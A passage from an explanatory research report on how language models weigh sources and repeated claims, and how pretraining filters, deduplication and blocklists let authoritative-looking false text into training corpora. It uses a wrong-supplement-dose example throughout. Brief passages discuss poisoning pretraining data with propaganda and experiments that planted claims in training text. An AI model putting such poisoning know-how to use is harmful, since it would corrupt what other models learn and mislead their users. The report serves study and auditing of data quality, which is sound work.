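In the first and third conditions, all the models came to favour the social media claim. In the second, they kept their original preference for the government.

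The contrast separates the number of sources from the number of times the text appears. A second copy of the same account's table is no evidence for a claim, yet it had nearly all the effect. Attributing that copy to a different account, which would be at least weak evidence, added less than four points. In the supplement example, a shift of 30 points would cut the probability of the right dose from 65% to 35%.

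Models mostly favored the repeated table even when it had no source and the other table did. Repetition had an even larger effect when neither table had a source, so naming a source reduced that effect somewhat.

Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, preferred the government to social media by only 3.4 points, and repeating the social media claim shifted that preference by 33.2 points. As a rough estimate, starting from an even split, the government's claim would fall from about 53% to about 20%. The government had one of the three tables, so counting alone would give it 33%. A repeated claim in the prompt can therefore get more than its proportional share. The experiment tested at most two copies against one, so it doesn't show what 34 pages would do against six.

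The models also had to answer immediately, without reasoning. When the researchers repeated the basic comparison of sources and added a third option, "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, and 11 of the 13 produced the same ranking as before.

### Training a model to ignore copies

Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but it did not restore the original ranking in most of them. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B. When a table appeared twice, they trained it towards the probabilities that the original model gave when each table appeared once. They also trained it to keep its answers to prompts without repetition close to the original model's.

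They trained it with newspapers and named people as sources, then tested it on government agencies and social media accounts. The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1. When the competing table had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6, but the preference for the government also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5.

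This is a promising result from one small model and one artificial task. The researchers acknowledge that deleting duplicates would also have worked there. The 34 supplement pages are harder because each words the claim differently. A model would have to recognise that they repeat one unsupported claim, while still giving proper weight to six pharmacists who had each checked the dose independently.

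### Stated trust and actual choices

Schuster and colleagues also asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible. Across 15 kinds of comparison and 13 models, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's choices and was stronger in 139 of 195 cases. In 38 cases it went in the opposite direction. Two large models, for example, favoured younger people when choosing between tables but rated older people as more credible. Asking a model which sources are credible is therefore an unreliable way to find out which ones influence it.

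*The SMeL Test* found a wider gap. Its documents were also about fictional subjects. They imitated sites ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to the message board 4chan and a fan fiction site, and each had a matching web address. Every model tested could correctly state which sources were better, and every prompt warned against using unreliable ones.

In the first task, the only relevant document came from an unreliable source, so the model should have declined to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 repeated the document's claim more than 99% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best but still repeated it 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the source.

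The second task added a reliable document that contradicted the unreliable one. For 11 of the 12 pairs of sources, o3 now failed to give the right answer in at most 8% of cases. GPT-4o failed in 10% to 34%. These models could evidently use the difference between sources, but they needed a more reliable document in the prompt to do so. When asked to write a summary, o3 included material from the unreliable document in 41% to 87% of cases.

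The first task is a small-scale data void. If a search returned ten of the 40 supplement pages at random, it would miss all six sound ones about 15% of the time. Judging by the results of this task, most models would then repeat the wrong dose even if they could tell that the pages were poor.

Some of Gemini's answers didn't reflect its own assessment of the sources. In one case it rated a Reuters article as more trustworthy than one from an unknown source, but still answered "I don't know" because the two disagreed. In another, it recognised in its reasoning that fan fiction isn't a factual source, then included in its summary a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

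Models also made more errors when both documents were real news articles with an invented detail added. GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20% on the generated documents to 29%, and Gemini's rose from 9% to 24%. The researchers suggest that the similar writing styles made the sources harder to tell apart. Pages that imitate a pharmacology handbook would probably cause the same difficulty.

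### Relevance and scholarly style

In an older experiment, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) looked at signs of credibility in the text itself. They collected real web paragraphs on contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. Models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 read one paragraph for each side and answered yes or no. A paragraph's win rate was the share of comparisons in which the model took its side. The prompts left out web addresses, so a model could judge a paragraph only by its content and style.

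The researchers then had a language model edit the paragraphs and compared these edits with a trivial one, which added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective generally had no benefit or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. The models' ratings of how convincing a paragraph was had little to do with its win rate.

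This is consistent with the ranking of sources, because Wan and colleagues varied the text without naming sources, while Schuster and colleagues varied the names instead of the text. Together, the experiments suggest that an explicit source name influences a model more than scholarly prose does, though the earlier one used models from 2023. They also suggest that a shop page titled with the user's exact question has an advantage over a pharmacology paper that mentions the dose in passing.

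### Newer models

Tests on more recent models mostly examine credentials or repetition separately, and none of those described here used the flagship models of late 2026.

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four small models act as social media users. One statement appeared in five successive feeds, and each model then rated its truth from 1 to 7 alongside statements it had not seen. Repetition raised the rating by about one point in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.1 in Llama-3.1-8B. It had no significant effect in OpenAI's GPT-5-nano.

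Llama-3.1-8B was also one of the 13 models that favoured repeated tables. Repetition can therefore decide which of two conflicting claims a model picks, but hardly change how true the model rates a claim that nothing contradicts.

Credentials still strongly influence recent models. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as they searched for products, hotels and academic papers. When the researchers swapped the source names on two equally suitable items, GPT-5.6-Luna chose an item 14 to 27 points more often if it had the name of a site the model preferred.

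Song and colleagues also looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When a model chose only one item, it typically picked the worse one 68% of the time if that item came from a site it preferred and the better one came from a site it tended to avoid. With the sites reversed, the figure was 2%. However, choosing a hotel is different from believing a claim, and a site's name can stand in for missing information. Adding the same suitable price to both products weakened the preference.

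*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that source preferences sometimes completely override the content, and that simple instructions often fail to correct them. However, a preference for reputable sources does not mean that models reject unreliable ones. In *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026), several open-weight search agents answered confidently from pages with obvious signs of unreliability.

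One result seems to count against repetition. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built fictional collections of websites in which several independent articles supported each true claim. They then placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could search and read without limit. The models rarely searched further when sources disagreed, so many of the articles supporting the true claims may never have reached the prompt. The false article was also written for the specific question, and that kind of relevance had helped in the 2024 experiment.

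Users may not learn that the sources disagree. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano conflicting passages on 100 of the contentious questions from Wan and colleagues. The models' answers contained many claims that one passage supported and another contradicted, about half of the total. Asking for a balanced answer lowered that share by less than two percentage points.

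A model's knowledge from training only partly protects it from misleading text in the prompt. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, chose 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Adding misleading text cut its accuracy to 33.8%. In a separate test, simulated peers gave wrong answers before the model replied. As the number of peers grew, accuracy fell from 90% to 80% when the model knew related facts well, and from 76% to 60% when it knew them poorly. The dose of an obscure supplement would almost certainly belong to the second group.

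### How far the results carry over to pretraining

These experiments apply directly to chatbots that search the web, but they are much weaker evidence about pretraining. The models preferred official names that were new to them, so they must have learned something general about kinds of sources at some stage of training. However, all of them had been through post-training, which may account for part of the ranking. A model can also recognise a poor source without learning less from it, as Slocum and colleagues found with documents labelled false.

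When both tables are in the prompt, a model can compare them directly and use the source names to choose between them. In pretraining, the pharmacology page and the shop pages usually appear far apart, often without a source name, so the model can compare them only through what its weights have retained.

Repetition probably also works differently in a prompt than in pretraining. The second table in the prompt was an exact copy, and language models readily continue patterns they have just seen. The reworded pages that survive deduplication have no such advantage in pretraining. The 30-point shift therefore can't be converted into a value for w, the weight of a sound document relative to a mass-produced one.

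Credentials might matter less in pretraining than in a prompt. A prompt makes the names visible and puts the claims side by side, which should favor credentials, yet a single extra copy was enough to outweigh them. On the other hand, pretraining could teach a model how accurate a source has been across thousands of subjects, as the experiments with random tags did on a small scale. The invented agencies in the prompts had no such record. Settling the question would require a training experiment.

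### The missing training experiment

Song and colleagues ran part of such an experiment. They trained three models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with one of two invented shops. When one shop's label appeared on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop in 70% to 75% of comparisons between equally good products. With an even split in training, they chose it about half the time. A source's record in training can therefore make models prefer that source, but these models were learning to choose between products in a prompt and had no new facts to remember.

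A full test would start with several thousand invented supplements, each with two possible doses. Documents from institutions would give one dose and documents from anonymous accounts the other, assigned at random so that neither set would be more plausible on average. The researchers would vary the ratio of institutional to anonymous documents from 1:1 to perhaps 1:50, reword every document enough to survive deduplication, and scatter them through a pretraining corpus. For some supplements, all the anonymous documents would come from one account, and for others from many, to separate the effect of the number of sources from the effect of repetition. For a further group, the documents would name no sources, leaving only style to distinguish the two sets.

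Some of the institutions would also need to be accurate on other subjects in the corpus and others inaccurate, so that the researchers could separate the effect of a track record from that of an impressive name. The model should have at least a billion parameters, since the effect of random tags first became noticeable at about that size.

After training, plain questions with no source in them would show which dose the model had learned, and questions about the number of capsules would show whether it had internalized it. If training gives each institutional document a constant weight w, the results should follow

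ln(odds of the institutions' dose) = ln(institutional documents / anonymous documents) + ln w

For example, if a model split evenly between the doses after seeing five institutional documents and 15 anonymous ones, w would be 3. If repetition decides the answer, w should be near 1 regardless of the sources' names or records, but if models learn which sources to trust, w should be higher for institutions with better records.

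Researchers could then put similar documents about new supplements in the same model's prompt. If the model favored the sources that had a high w in training, researchers could use prompt experiments, which take little compute, to predict what a model will learn from a corpus.

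## Whether quality filters remove text that only looks authoritative

What a model learns about the supplement also depends on which of the 40 documents pass the developers' quality filters, the rules and classifiers that select documents for the pretraining corpus. The best-documented filters measure properties other than reliability, such as a page's layout, its resemblance to a reference collection, or its usefulness for teaching. If filters detected unreliable pages, they would exclude most of the 34 mass-produced ones, and how a model weighs those pages would matter much less.

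### Rules, duplicates and blocklists

The simplest filters are hand-written rules. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) lists the rules used to create C4, the cleaned version of Common Crawl. They delete lines that have fewer than three words or don't end in a punctuation mark. They also discard whole pages that have fewer than five sentences, contain "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, or use any word on a list of obscenities.

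In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) chose rules for FineWeb more systematically. They compared a better and a worse set of pages on over 50 statistics, used the differences to pick 16 possible rules, and trained small models to see which rules helped. The three they kept remove pages on which few lines end in punctuation, many lines repeat, or most lines are very short. Together, these rules cut about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. Such rules might remove a pharmacist's forum post, but a machine-written article passes them easily because chatbots write complete, punctuated sentences.

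FineWeb's settings show how much rewording it takes to escape deduplication. If two pages share a fraction s of their five-word sequences, the probability that the software matches them is

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

The chance that two pages match is 92% when s is 0.8, 56% when it is 0.7, and only about 5% when it is 0.5. However, FineWeb keeps just one page from each chain of matches, so if page A matches B and B matches C, it removes two of the three. The 34 supplement pages form 561 pairs. If every pair shared half its sequences, about 30 pairs would match, which would probably link enough pages for FineWeb to remove most of them. If every pair shared 30%, fewer than one match would be expected.

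FineWeb also deduplicates each of its 96 crawls separately, so an unchanged page can appear once for every crawl that captured it. Penedo and colleagues chose this after finding that deduplication across crawls could remove better text than it kept. In one crawl from 2013, the 10% it kept had more advertisements and keyword lists than the 90% it removed.

This choice can help older pages. Suppose 20 crawls captured each accurate supplement page and only four captured each of the newer mass-produced ones. The corpus would then have 120 copies with the right dose and 136 with the wrong one, so the wrong dose's share would fall from 85% to 53%.

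Developers also block some web addresses before they process any text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a combined blocklist and a score for the address itself. FineWeb's blocklist is for adult content. RefinedWeb also blocked Wikipedia and the preprint site arXiv, because developers usually add those to training data separately. A site's presence on a blocklist therefore doesn't mean that anyone considers it unreliable.

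### Classifiers trained on reference text

Another approach is to look for web pages that resemble a chosen collection of good text. *CCNet* (2019) describes small language models trained on Wikipedia in 48 languages. The better a model predicted a page, the more the page resembled Wikipedia and the better its score.

For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell reference text from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The reference text was Wikipedia, books, and WebText, a collection of pages linked in Reddit posts with enough upvotes. In the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*, Held describes the filter as keeping only the pages that the classifier got wrong, since every page it scored came from Common Crawl.

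The filter did not use a fixed cut-off. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, it drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus the page's score. With the paper's setting of α = 9, the NumPy function it used gives

P(keep) = 1 / (2 − score)^9

The filter always keeps a page with a score of 1, and it keeps 42% of pages that score 0.9, 2.6% of those that score 0.5, and 0.2% of those that score 0. The randomness was meant to let in a few pages unlike the reference text. *The Pile* (2021) applied the same rule with a similar classifier and chose a looser setting, α = 3, which kept 24% of documents, compared with 6% at α = 9.

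Later developers changed the reference text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared filters by training models on the text each one kept. The best classifier, known as the DCLM classifier, was trained with positive examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of synthetic instructions and answers for training assistants, and high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers kept the 10% of pages that it scored highest.

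Seven-billion-parameter models averaged 41.0 on 22 benchmark tasks with this classifier, compared with 35.7 when Wikipedia was the reference text and 37.5 with a mixture like GPT-3's. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the classifier favors text that reads like a clear answer to a question, rather than an encyclopedia article or a book. A supplement shop would write a page titled "How much should I take each day?" in the same style.

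### Scores from a language model

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Under their prompt, a page earns points one at a time, and none of the five depends on whether the page is correct. The first is for some basic information on an educational topic, the second for addressing education more directly, and the third for coherently introducing key ideas from school curricula. The fourth requires a clear, consistent style and substantial content at grade-school level, and the fifth requires detailed reasoning that is easy to follow.

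Rating all of FineWeb this way would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small model to imitate the ratings. They kept pages it scored 3 or higher, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The small model takes in at most 512 tokens, so an error after that point cannot affect a page's score unless a developer splits the page up.

Penedo and colleagues aimed the prompt at school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. This is sensible for a general corpus, but it could lower the scores of the supplement's sound pages. A pharmacology handbook is too advanced to earn the fourth and fifth points, while a chatbot can easily write a friendly introduction to herbal medicine that gives the wrong dose.

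Recent pipelines mostly extend these methods. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an Italian-made model, reports using FineWeb-Edu itself. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes scoring German web pages separately for coherence, information value and educational quality, with a strict subset of pages that pass on all three. *MiniCPM4* (2025) reports a classifier whose positive examples include textbook-style text written by language models. Such a classifier could well give machine-written herbals a high score.

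*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested what survived when web pages with injected propaganda went through steps from the pipeline behind Olmo 3. That pipeline supplements the simple rules described earlier with blocklists and a quality classifier that has a different threshold for each topic. Adding a deduplication step did not change what survived.

*Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) does mention accuracy. Its pipeline has a language model look for faults in sample documents, with instructions that describe good text as "Factually sound and logically complete". The model can apply this standard only to subjects it already knows. It might catch a herbal medicine book that recommends a 300 g dose of a powder, but if the powder is obscure, it can't tell whether the right dose is 0.3 g or 3 g.

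Developers might get better results by asking a language model whether a page looks mass-produced. In the experiments on planted claims, Llama rated most of the generated documents as highly artificial, although it treated their claims as true after being trained on them. Developers could filter on this rating without knowing the right dose, but the filter would also remove accurate machine-written pages, and producers could make their pages look less artificial to avoid it.

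### Reliable and unreliable news

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of whether more accurate text gets higher quality scores. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's filter, so the researchers rebuilt it from the published description, using Wikipedia, books and an open copy of WebText as the reference text. Their version correctly distinguished reference text from Common Crawl about 92% of the time.

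They then scored 9,900 articles from news outlets with high ratings for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings. The difference between the two sets of scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and many articles from unreliable outlets got high scores.

The test could have missed a small difference between reliable and unreliable articles, but the sample was large enough to rule out a big one. If the test used all 17,600 articles, the p-value implies that the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that passed the filter differed by no more than about two percentage points at any cut-off. The ratings apply to whole outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish accurate articles, which would make a difference harder to detect. Even so, a filter this insensitive would do almost nothing to keep unreliable news out.

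The scores depended much more on subject and style. Gururangan and colleagues also collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after adjusting for length and pronouns. Doubling an article's length raised its score by nine points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by five. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas also scored higher.

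Essays from an English-language exam showed the same pattern. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (r = 0.12) and depended far more on which question the candidate had answered. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored highest by a wide margin. The filter also scored prize-winning poetry and plays below amateur fan fiction.

A forum post in which a pharmacist writes "I tell my patients to take 0.3 g" would score lower because it is short, personal and informal. The mass-produced pages can be made long and impersonal with no extra effort.

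This test covered one filter design from 2020, and a modern classifier might separate the two kinds of news better. But none of the newer filters described above has a published comparison of this kind, and the wording of FineWeb-Edu's prompt gives little reason to expect a large improvement.

### The same page in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested newer classifiers by having a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the original information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

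All three classifiers gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. FineWeb-Edu's mean rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two rose by slightly more. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten pages reached the threshold of 3 when their originals had scored 2 or less. That is a large share for a filter that normally keeps about 8% of FineWeb's text. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers tested.

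Some of the increase may be deserved. The FineWeb-Edu prompt's criteria include coherence and good organisation, and rewriting a cluttered page can make it more useful for teaching. The researchers acknowledge that the language model may also have added or dropped information. But a tidier version of a page with a false claim still contains that claim and is more likely to enter the corpus.

The experiment is also indirect evidence about machine-generated text, since a language model wrote all the higher-scoring versions. But it can't show whether the classifiers give higher scores to machine writing in particular or to any writing in an encyclopedic style, including a person's.

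The ratings that these classifiers imitate seem to be part of the problem. Three students rated each of 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers chose pages on which rewriting changed the classifier's score most, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

### Why filtering still raises benchmark scores

Developers use these filters because they improve results on the usual benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of text and found that FineWeb-Edu raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that even simple rules helped a German model considerably.

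These tests measure knowledge, so a filter that improves scores on them must help models learn some true things. The filter also removes some fringe text. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse than one trained on FineWeb at predicting text from 4chan and several misogynist forums, but better at predicting Wikipedia's articles on nutrition and self-care. This suggests that FineWeb-Edu contains less text like those forums and more like those articles. A conspiracy theory in a forum rant is therefore less likely to pass the filter than the same theory in an article laid out like an encyclopedia entry.

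Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple and Oxford, examined why classifiers like those of GPT-3 and DCLM raise scores. If such a classifier is as accurate as possible, a page x gets the score

score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of that page in the reference text and in the web crawl. A page can therefore score well because it resembles the reference text or because it is unlike most of the web. A type of page that is four times as probable in the reference text as on the web gets 0.8, even if it is rare in both.

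The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective subsets of a web corpus. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to science questions. But with most reference collections, the strictest filtering made models worse at predicting the reference text itself, in some cases worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web. The researchers conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages, since these results show that the classifiers were not simply finding more text like the reference collection.

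The researchers also tested whether the scores behave like a general measure of quality. If they did, a model trained on the best text should learn faster and therefore predict even worse text well. This mostly happened when the researchers created "worse" text by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they ranked pages by classifier score. They conclude that the scores have more to do with similarity of style or subject than with general quality.

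Filtering can raise benchmark scores even if it leaves in false text that looks authoritative. A classifier that removes spam, menus and keyword lists increases the share of training text about science and history, most of which is broadly right. Benchmarks cover such subjects because examiners can agree on the answers. A wrong dose for an obscure supplement would not change the scores, just as standard medical tests did not detect the false text in the poisoning experiment described earlier.

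Human judgement isn't an obvious replacement either. Li, Fang and colleagues found that people's quality ratings had only limited value for choosing training text to raise benchmark scores. Developers also can't simply filter less and rely on larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that training on raw Common Crawl would eventually beat the filters it tested, but that this could take up to about 10^30 computing operations, roughly 90 million times as many as the largest standard DataComp-LM run.

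### What filters do to the supplement's odds

Suppose a filter keeps 90% of the polished mass-produced pages about the supplement and 50% of the plain sound ones. On average, 30.6 mass-produced and three sound pages remain, so the wrong dose's share rises from 85% to 91%. More generally, a filter multiplies the odds of the wrong dose by the ratio of the two pass rates:

odds after filtering = (34/6) × (pass rate of mass-produced pages / pass rate of sound pages)

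To make the two doses equally common, a filter would have to pass sound pages at 5.7 times the rate of mass-produced ones. A strict rule like GPT-3's can easily make the imbalance worse. If mass-produced pages score 0.9 and sound ones 0.5, the rule passes the mass-produced pages at about 16 times the rate of the sound ones, and the wrong dose's share reaches 99%.

A filter that treats both groups alike leaves the expected odds unchanged, but it can still do harm if it keeps very few pages. If each page independently had an 8% chance of passing, the filter would remove all six sound pages 61% of the time, but all 34 mass-produced ones only 6% of the time. The corpus would often contain only the wrong dose. But only about three pages would remain on average, so the model might not learn a dose at all.

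### Selecting by publisher

Filters based on a page's publisher can avoid some of these problems. Some selective corpora already contain a far larger share of text from established publishers than the web does, which is one reason for optimism. George Wukoson and Joey Fortuna, two executives at the media company Ziff Davis, measured this share in several public corpora. According to Digital Content Next, the publishers' trade group, they found that major media companies supplied 0.44% of Common Crawl but 12.04% of OpenWebText2, an open collection modelled on WebText.

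Ziff Davis has an interest in this result because the more AI developers depend on publishers, the more they might have to pay. Axios' *Ziff Davis study says AI firms rely on publisher data* (2024) reports that the company had not yet made a major licensing deal with an AI firm and wanted the study to inform its negotiations.

The basic pattern is still credible. Gururangan and colleagues, who had no such interest, found that 1% of the domains in OpenWebText, an earlier copy of WebText, supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and The Guardian each supplied about 1.5%.

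But the 27-fold difference does not show that quality filters recognise good publishers. People selected the pages in OpenWebText2 by sharing links on Reddit. A classifier trained on those pages learns their vocabulary and style, which an unreliable outlet can copy. That would explain how a filter trained on a corpus full of established newspapers could give reliable and unreliable news the same scores.

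Links between sites may also indicate reputation. Li, Fang and colleagues tried keeping the top 20% of pages by PageRank, a measure based on how other pages link to them. Models trained on these pages averaged 26.1 on the benchmarks, compared with 27.5 without the PageRank filter and 30.2 with the best classifier. The benchmarks do not measure source reliability, but a developer choosing filters by benchmark score would have rejected this one.

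### A filter for Russian state propaganda

The Latvian language company Tilde went further and removed particular sources because of what they publish. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. The team was concerned that Russian state-controlled media fill the public web with false claims that then reach language models.

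The team first used blacklists of web domains linked to propaganda and misinformation, many of which are banned in the European Union by bodies such as Latvia's National Electronic Mass Media Council. The Russian data still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western text, so the team used a standard topic model to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of Russian documents.

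The second step was probably necessary to remove most of the propaganda. In the Chinese corpus that Waight and colleagues examined, only 12.2% of the documents with state-coordinated text came from known government or news domains, so a list of such domains would have missed nearly nine in ten.

Deleting whole groups also removes accurate text. Careful histories of the Second World War and reports by exiled Russian journalists could easily share enough words with propaganda on the same subjects to be grouped with it. The deletion may leave a data void in Russian on the subjects where propaganda is most common. The model might fill it with what it learned in other languages, including Ukrainian and Latvian. Nobody has published a test of this, and the five benchmarks the team used cover grammar, reading comprehension and exam knowledge.

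The main objection to such filters is that someone has to decide which sources to exclude. A media council that published its list would at least let outsiders see and dispute its choices, which is much harder to do with a classifier's weights. But a government could use the same method to keep its critics out of a national model. Even well-informed judges change their minds, as when State Media Monitor moved Voice of America's parent agency from independent to controlled in 2025.

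Using a language model to rate sources does not remove the problem. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) describes Llama 3.3's ratings of domains that were new to it. The model correctly gave one unreliable site a low rating, but its reason was that it could find no information about the site. It also gave a low rating to a think tank that Media Bias/Fact Check rates highly, citing ideological bias. A pharmacist's small website would probably be as unfamiliar to the model as the supplement sellers' sites.

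A good list, if one existed, could make the right dose the majority in the supplement example. Suppose it blocked the domains of 30 of the 34 mass-produced pages and, by mistake, one of the six sound ones. Four pages would then give the wrong dose and five the right one, so the wrong dose's share would fall from 85% to 44%. Adding the style filter from the previous example would leave an expected 3.6 pages with the wrong dose and 2.5 with the right one, which would raise the wrong dose's share to 59%. If the list instead caught only 12% of the mass-produced pages, close to the rate in the Chinese corpus, and still blocked one sound page, the wrong dose's share would be about 86%, slightly higher than with no list.

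Labelling documents with their domains and buying printed books from before 2022, both discussed earlier, are alternatives to deleting sources.

### How to audit a filter

An auditor with access to a corpus's raw pages could find out whether its filters favour reliable text. The auditor would choose several hundred factual questions with known answers, including many on obscure subjects, and collect the raw pages that answer them. Experts would mark each page right or wrong without seeing its quality score, and note its subject, its publisher and whether a machine probably wrote it. The auditor would then run every page through the pipeline and record which stage, if any, removed it.

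The main result would be how often right and wrong pages on the same question pass the filter. The question has to be the same because, as the exam essays showed, the subject can affect scores far more than the quality of the answer. Reliably detecting a difference between pass rates of 50% and 60% takes roughly 390 pages of each kind. If the wrong pages passed more often, the filter would be making the corpus less accurate on those subjects, even if it raised benchmark scores.

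A test that takes less work would use pairs of pages that differ in only one respect. Changing a supplement's dose from 3 g to 0.3 g would show whether the filter responds to accuracy at all. Rewriting the page in another style while keeping the dose the same would show how much it responds to appearance. A classifier that reads only the page is unlikely to detect a wrong dose for an obscure supplement, so the test would be most informative for well-known facts.

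Outsiders can already do part of this audit for open corpora. Li, Haider and colleagues built a list of 1,183 web addresses belonging to 640 state media outlets, and anyone could use it to count those outlets' pages in a corpus before and after filtering. The comparison would show which owners a filter favours, but someone would still have to check the claims on the pages. For commercial models, only the developers have the raw pages and the filters, so they would have to run the audit themselves or give an outside auditor access.

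## Whether fringe claims survive larger models and later training

Unreliable text that passes the filters would do less harm if larger models were better at rejecting it, or if post-training corrected what a model had learned from it. Early evidence on model size was discouraging, as two teams found in 2021 that larger models repeated more falsehoods than smaller ones.

### Conspiracy theories from GPT-2

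Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021), in *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*, studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They collected 257 Wikipedia pages on conspiracy topics and asked ten people whether they had heard of a conspiracy theory about each one. They kept the 17 topics, such as the moon landing and the Kennedy assassination, for which at least six people had. For each topic they wrote a neutral opening, such as "The Earth is", and had the model continue it 20 times.

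Seven people then judged whether each text affirmed a known conspiracy theory, and the researchers checked the texts with the most votes. A text that called the flat Earth a conspiracy theory did not count. GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) affirmed a theory in nearly 10% of its 340 texts. The medium version (345 million) did so about half as often, and the small version (117 million) did so in just over 1%.

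GPT-2 Large generally affirmed more conspiracy theories when Levy and colleagues lowered its temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. The increase came from six topics, including 9/11, the Holocaust and the moon landing, and the researchers concluded that the model had memorised theories on these topics especially well. But the rate dipped slightly when the model always chose the most probable next word, so a conspiracy theory was often a likely continuation, though not the most likely one.

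The researchers had no access to GPT-2's training data, so they could not tell whether the model had copied a document, restated its ideas or made up the text. The smallest model's low rate may also be partly due to less coherent writing, since rambling text is less likely to affirm anything.

### TruthfulQA and the effect of size

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the set of questions about common misconceptions mentioned earlier, tested the effect of size more thoroughly. It was designed to measure "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are probable given the training text. A larger model should make fewer multiplication errors, but it may be more likely to say that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because it should imitate its training text better.

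Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. They tested one set on the largest version of GPT-3, discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" was acceptable.

The best model was GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. It was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. In the open GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

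Larger models also did worse when they had to choose between true and false answers, which ruled out evasive replies. This addresses the objection that small models scored well on open-ended questions by giving useless answers. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

Selecting questions that GPT-3 got wrong also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend without such selection. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, so odd phrasing does not explain the result.

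### Why newer scores say little about obscure topics

The relationship between model size and truthfulness has since changed. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared benchmark scores for reasoning and truthfulness across 63 pretrained models from 16 families. Below about 3.5 billion parameters, models that scored higher on reasoning tended to score lower on truthfulness. Above that size, the two scores rose together, as they did among 34 frontier models from ten laboratories (r = 0.72).

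The turning point is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, and it depends on the training data. A one-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi, trained on carefully selected text, resembled models ten times its size trained on web text. GPT-3 was far above the turning point and still did badly, so size alone can't explain the improvement.

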